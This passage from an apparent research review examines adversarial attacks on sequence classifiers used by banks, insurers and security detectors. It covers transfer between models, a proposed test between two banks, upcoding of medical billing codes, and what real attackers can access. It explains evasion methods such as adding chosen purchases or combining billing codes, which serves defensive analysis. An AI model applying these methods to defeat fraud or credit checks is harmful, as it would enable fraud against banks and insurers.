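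*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks that alter a model's input from attacks that alter its internal representation, which helps to explain what can transfer between two models. If two networks compute exactly the same function, any altered input that fools one must fool the other. But a change to the internal representation may not transfer, because the networks may represent the same input differently. Suppose one network stores a payment as the vector (a, b), the other stores it as (b, a), and both use a as the score. Subtracting 1 from the first number in each vector lowers the first network's score by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged.

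CASCADA searches among such internal vectors, so the altered vector itself would be useless against another bank's model, but the list of purchases that the decoder produces from it might transfer. For the same reason, an attacker can't take the direction in which a purchase model's vectors moved and apply it to a news classifier, unless the two spaces happen to be aligned.

All these explanations apply only when both models are wrong. If an edit has changed the correct label, as may have happened in the loan explanations and the rewritten hate speech, agreement between models doesn't show that they share a fault. Transfer to many independent models is therefore a reason to recheck the label.

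### A test between two banks

No published study seems to have tested whether sequences altered to fool one bank's classifier also fool another bank's, or whether such attacks transfer between hospitals or between classifiers for different kinds of event data. The bank studies train the target and substitute classifiers on different customers of the same bank, so they test transfer only between samples from one population.

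Two banks could run the missing experiment as follows:

1. They agree on merchant codes, amount bins and a definition of default.
2. Bank A trains two networks on separate groups of its own clients, and bank B trains one of the same design on its clients.
3. A researcher selects clients of bank B whom all three networks classify correctly.
4. He adds a few purchases to each history to fool the first of bank A's networks.
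5. He gives the altered histories to the other two networks, and repeats the test with the same number of random purchases.

The success rate on bank A's second network serves as a ceiling, since that network differs from the first only in its clients, and the success rate of random purchases serves as a floor. Suppose the altered histories fool the second network 50% of the time and random purchases fool bank B's network 5% of the time. If the altered histories fool bank B's network 45% of the time, the weakness is not peculiar to one bank's data, but if they fool it 7% of the time, it probably is. The researcher could then repeat the test with boosted trees at bank B to find out how much the result depends on architecture.

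Even if the transfer rate is high, both models may be right. If the added purchases are from casinos, for example, clients who gamble may really default more often at both banks. Bank B could check this by looking up how often its clients with similar histories and purchases defaulted. If they defaulted no more often than other clients, the models share a mistake.

A smaller version may already be possible. The Age 1 and Age 2 datasets both sort clients into four age groups by their purchases, and Fursov and colleagues took their data from three institutions. If these two datasets come from different banks and their codes and age groups match, a researcher could add the about 15 merchant codes that Concat FGSM used repeatedly on Age 1 to histories from Age 2. This would be equivalent to a word-replacement rule, but for purchases, and would need no new search.

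Testing whether classifiers of purchases and diagnoses share a weakness requires a different experiment, because the change to the sequences must be defined without naming any codes. A researcher could replace the last five events in each sequence with random ones, then do the same with five earlier events, and compare how many correct predictions become wrong. Logs of program calls would be a useful third domain. Attackers can't simply delete calls, because the program has to keep working. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* that attackers mostly insert irrelevant calls or replace existing ones with calls that have a similar function.

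Strong dependence on the last events may be justified, since a recent diagnosis may be more informative than an old one. To test this, the researcher could train a second model without the last five events. Suppose that replacing those events makes 40% of the first model's correct answers wrong, but the second model is only one percentage point less accurate than the first was on unaltered data. The first model then relied heavily on events that it barely needed for accuracy. If the second model is 15 points less accurate, much of that reliance was justified.

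Finding this undue reliance in all three domains would support the claim of a shared weakness. If only recurrent networks had it, the cause would be the architecture, and a bank could avoid it by choosing a different one. If it appeared in purchases but not in diagnoses, the claim would fail for those two domains, even if the same attack method succeeded in both.

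## What is known from systems in use

All the attacks described so far took place in experiments or contests. People certainly try to get past fraud detectors, spam filters and insurers' checks, but it is harder to find out how. A borrower is gaming the system if he avoids casinos before applying for a loan because he has heard that banks dislike them. In a computed attack, someone uses the target model or a substitute to search for a change that works. The experiments measure only computed attacks, so evidence of gaming doesn't confirm their results.

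### Evasion by simple means

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples because real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the remaining phishing pages, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

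This sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A computed attack that stopped at the boundary between the two classes would probably be among them, but one that the detector misclassified with high confidence would never have reached the experts. The data are therefore good evidence that old tricks still cause trouble, but weaker evidence that nobody uses new ones. The researchers answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

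In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Researchers in this field usually measure an attack's effort by its query count, which would make the third-placed team much less efficient, but a criminal might well prefer its quicker method. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner of the credit-default tournament did use a computed search, but the organisers had given him a model and labelled clients to work with.

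Later papers add little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It notes, among other problems, that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, and that it isn't clear who else would want to.

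### Choosing billing codes for payment

Medical billing is the best-known possible example of a real attack on a sequence of codes. In the United States, payment for treating a patient often depends on the diagnosis codes that the hospital or doctor submits. In the *Science* policy article *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) pointed out that providers want to maximise these payments and insurers want to minimise them. Insurers had already invested heavily in machine learning to process the codes, so providers had a reason to look for inputs that produced the decision they wanted.

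In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) wrote that upcoding, the practice of choosing billing codes that pay more, is arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms. They also described a subtler possibility, in which each code is true but the combination brings an unusually high payment. However, their experiments attacked classifiers of medical images, so they did not test the analogy to billing codes.

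Under ordinary billing rules, some combinations of true codes bring a higher payment than the same codes would separately. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, explains that the US agency in charge of Medicare allows providers to add diagnoses that make a patient more expensive to treat. Its payment formula contains interaction terms, which raise the payment further when a patient has both diabetes and congestive heart failure. Suppose the formula adds 0.3 to a patient's risk score for diabetes, 0.3 for heart failure and another 0.1 for having both. Adding heart failure to a diabetic's record then raises the score by 0.4 instead of 0.3. This violates the condition that greedy search's guarantee depends on, but a billing clerk can find such combinations by reading the formula, without any search.

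Upcoding counts as an adversarial attack in the strict sense only if the record is accurate, or at least defensible, and the algorithm still gives the wrong answer. If the patient has both diseases, the higher payment is probably right and there is no adversarial example. If he has never had heart failure, the provider has committed fraud, but the formula has made no error on the record it received.

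*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) defends the wider use of the term, noting that a 2004 paper on adversarial classification already discussed fraud detection alongside spam. That is a fair historical point, but upcoding that counts as an attack under the wider definition is not evidence that anyone has used a method such as DILMA or MedAttacker.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that a doctor may alter an entry because the system would otherwise wrongly refuse to pay for care the patient needs. Slee calls this a workaround, an input designed to correct a model's mistake rather than cause one. A researcher in a laboratory can tell workarounds from attacks because they know the right answer, but in a disputed claim the doctor and the insurer may disagree about it, and both kinds of edit look the same in the record. Strict controls on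 altered records would therefore also stop some doctors from correcting errors.

Figures for medical fraud don't measure attacks on classifiers either. The 2018 paper cites an estimate of up to $272 billion for the United States in 2011, but medical fraud takes many forms. *The Emerging Risk of AI Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (2026) attributes the large majority of documented losses to schemes by providers and organised crime. The provider schemes it lists include kickbacks, billing for services that nobody provided, and upcoding. *Upcoding in medicare* treats the first two as outright fraud, separate from upcoding. A clinic that bills for an invented visit may need to fool a classifier, but it can do so by making the visit look ordinary.

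### What an outsider lacks

The most direct evidence on access to real systems comes from a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked what third parties could see or submit. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that met the conditions for a white-box attack by an outsider, while 34.6% described one that met the conditions for a black-box attack.

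Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published attacks need. Of 11 papers on black-box attacks, mostly on images, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of survey respondents reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research has concentrated on an uncommon case. This somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because systems with higher limits or no limit also allow that many queries. If those systems are included, an attack that needs a few hundred queries would be possible on up to 29% of the systems. 36.5% of respondents said that outsiders could make no queries at all.

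These figures are weak evidence about banks, because finance and insurance accounted for only 4.8% of the sample, or about 13 people. The survey also grouped clients with employees, separately from third parties, so the outsiders in these percentages may not include a bank's own cardholders.

An attacker who wanted to use the published methods on a live bank model would be missing several things that the experiments provided.

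| What the attacker lacks | Where experiments provided it | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled histories from the same bank | 2021 bank study, credit-default tournament | The substitute has learned from similar clients |
| A score after each attempt | MedAttacker, SurvAttack, TREPAT | The attacker can tell which edits help |
| Control over past events | CASCADA, DILMA, credit-default tournament | Any event in the record can change |
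| Knowledge of the rules and human checks around the model | Nearly all of them, by leaving the checks out | A changed prediction means a changed decision |

Obtaining a bank's client histories is difficult for an outsider, since only 6.6% of survey respondents said that third parties could access their training data. An outsider can try using a public dataset from another bank instead, but the attack then has to transfer between banks, which nobody seems to have tested.

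An attacker who can't see the model's score can't use most query-based searches. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model, its outputs or its training data. An attacker in that position must rely entirely on transfer. Someone using stolen cards at least learns whether each payment went through.

In the 2021 black-box tests, adding purchases worked about as well as replacing them, so being unable to change past events is not a large handicap for a cardholder attempting an attack. That limit does, however, push the cardholder towards the attacks that the bank's detector caught almost every time.

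The gap created by checks around the model is the hardest to measure. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. A bank might verify an applicant's income before lending. If an attack changed the model's answer for 56% of applicants and an independent check stopped 70% of those, the attack would succeed for about 17% of all applicants.

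A 2026 survey of financial AI by Zeng and colleagues describes models that increasingly make the main decision, with automated steps after it and few opportunities for human oversight. A wrong answer can trigger further decisions, and the bank may later retrain the model on the results. The survey lists transfer attacks on fraud detectors among its 17 types of threat. It covers papers that propose, test or analyse attacks and defences, so it describes what researchers consider feasible and doesn't estimate how often criminals carry out such attacks.

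The two accounts may each be right, but about different firms. A bank that pays out small loans automatically has fewer chances to catch an error than one whose staff review each application, even if both use the same classifier.

The gaps are also much smaller for some attackers. A bank employee may have access to the model, the data and the rules. A clinic writes its own patients' records, learns whether the insurer has paid each claim and employs people who know the billing rules. It would still need a substitute for the insurer's model, but it is much more like the attacker in the experiments than a cardholder is. However, CASCADA and DILMA both did worst on insurance records, where the experiments' assumptions about the attacker are most realistic.

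### Models now used for payments

The bank experiments mostly attacked small recurrent networks, which are neither lenders' traditional choice nor their newest. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry standard in credit scoring is to convert transactions by hand into summary features. The boosted trees in the credit-default tournament are therefore closer to ordinary practice than the GRU the organisers supplied.

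Braithwaite and colleagues at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, present nuFormer, a transformer that reads the transactions directly. They trained it on about 500 billion tokens and deployed it to all customers in one of the bank's markets. The system still uses the summary features, which a second network reads, and the two networks are trained together. The combined model improved ROC AUC by a relative 1.25%, which would raise a score of 0.75 to about 0.76.

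Visa has described two transformer models for card payments. The model in *TransactionGPT* (2025) combines three specialised transformers, which encode the features of a payment, the payment as a whole and the sequence of payments. The model in *TREASURE* (2025) predicts 16 attributes of a cardholder's next transaction and also helps to detect abnormal behaviour. It has only three layers, with vectors of 256 numbers, and is far smaller than a large language model. A bigger difference from the contest's GRU is the amount of training data. *CADENCE* (2026) reports training on six billion card transactions, while the GRU learned from at most 15 million (50,000 clients with 300 transactions each).

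None of the attack studies discussed above tested nuFormer or Visa's models, and the older results are not enough to predict how those models would perform. A model trained on more data might give very little weight to two extra phone top-ups. A model that predicts the next payment could also detect attacks by flagging purchases it gave a very low probability. That would probably catch attacks that produce implausible histories, such as Concat FGSM.

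The effect of combining two kinds of input is harder to guess. The tournament's attacks on a recurrent network barely affected tree-based models. But nuFormer computes a single score from both the sequence and the summary features, so an attacker might need to change only the transformer's contribution. How far this would move the final score depends on how much weight the model gives to each part.

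Unlike the older bank models, the new models also take text descriptions of transactions as input. NuFormer does this, and *CADENCE* describes another model, PRAGMA, that splits such text into pieces of words. Descriptions can be misspelled, unlike merchant codes, so a customer who can write part of one, such as a note on a transfer, may be able to use character changes like those that transferred so well between text classifiers. The bank could prevent this by removing text that customers write themselves.

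### What the lack of reported cases can show

In 2019, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". The search of the AI Incident Database a few years later is consistent with this. However, Grosse and colleagues mention that an earlier survey of practitioners had recorded cases of evasion in practice. Companies may tell researchers about incidents they don't report publicly, though respondents might also count simple gaming as evasion.

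A lack of reports in a public database is stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against occasional ones. If one computed attack in 100 became public, independently of the others, the chance that none became public would be about 37% after 100 attacks and less than 1% after 500. Nobody knows the actual publication rate. It may be far lower for banks, which have little to gain from announcing that their credit models are easy to fool.

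The bank may not recognise an attack. When a borrower defaults, the bank learns that the model's prediction was wrong, but not why. Credit models as weak as those in the tournament make many ordinary errors, so a few deliberate evasions would be almost impossible to spot. With card fraud, the cardholder usually notices the stolen money and complains, but the bank can't tell from the complaint how the payment got past the detector. An insurer may never learn that a claim it paid was false.

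A bank could look in its own records for traces of a computed attack, such as repeated use of a few merchant codes, which is typical of Concat FGSM. It would have reason to investigate if clients who defaulted despite good scores had made unusually many purchases under a few codes shortly before applying, while other approved clients had not. This wouldn't prove that anyone had computed the purchases, because borrowers might have learned from each other which spending helps. If the bank found no such pattern, a clumsy large-scale attack would be unlikely, but one person with a better search method could still have gone unnoticed.
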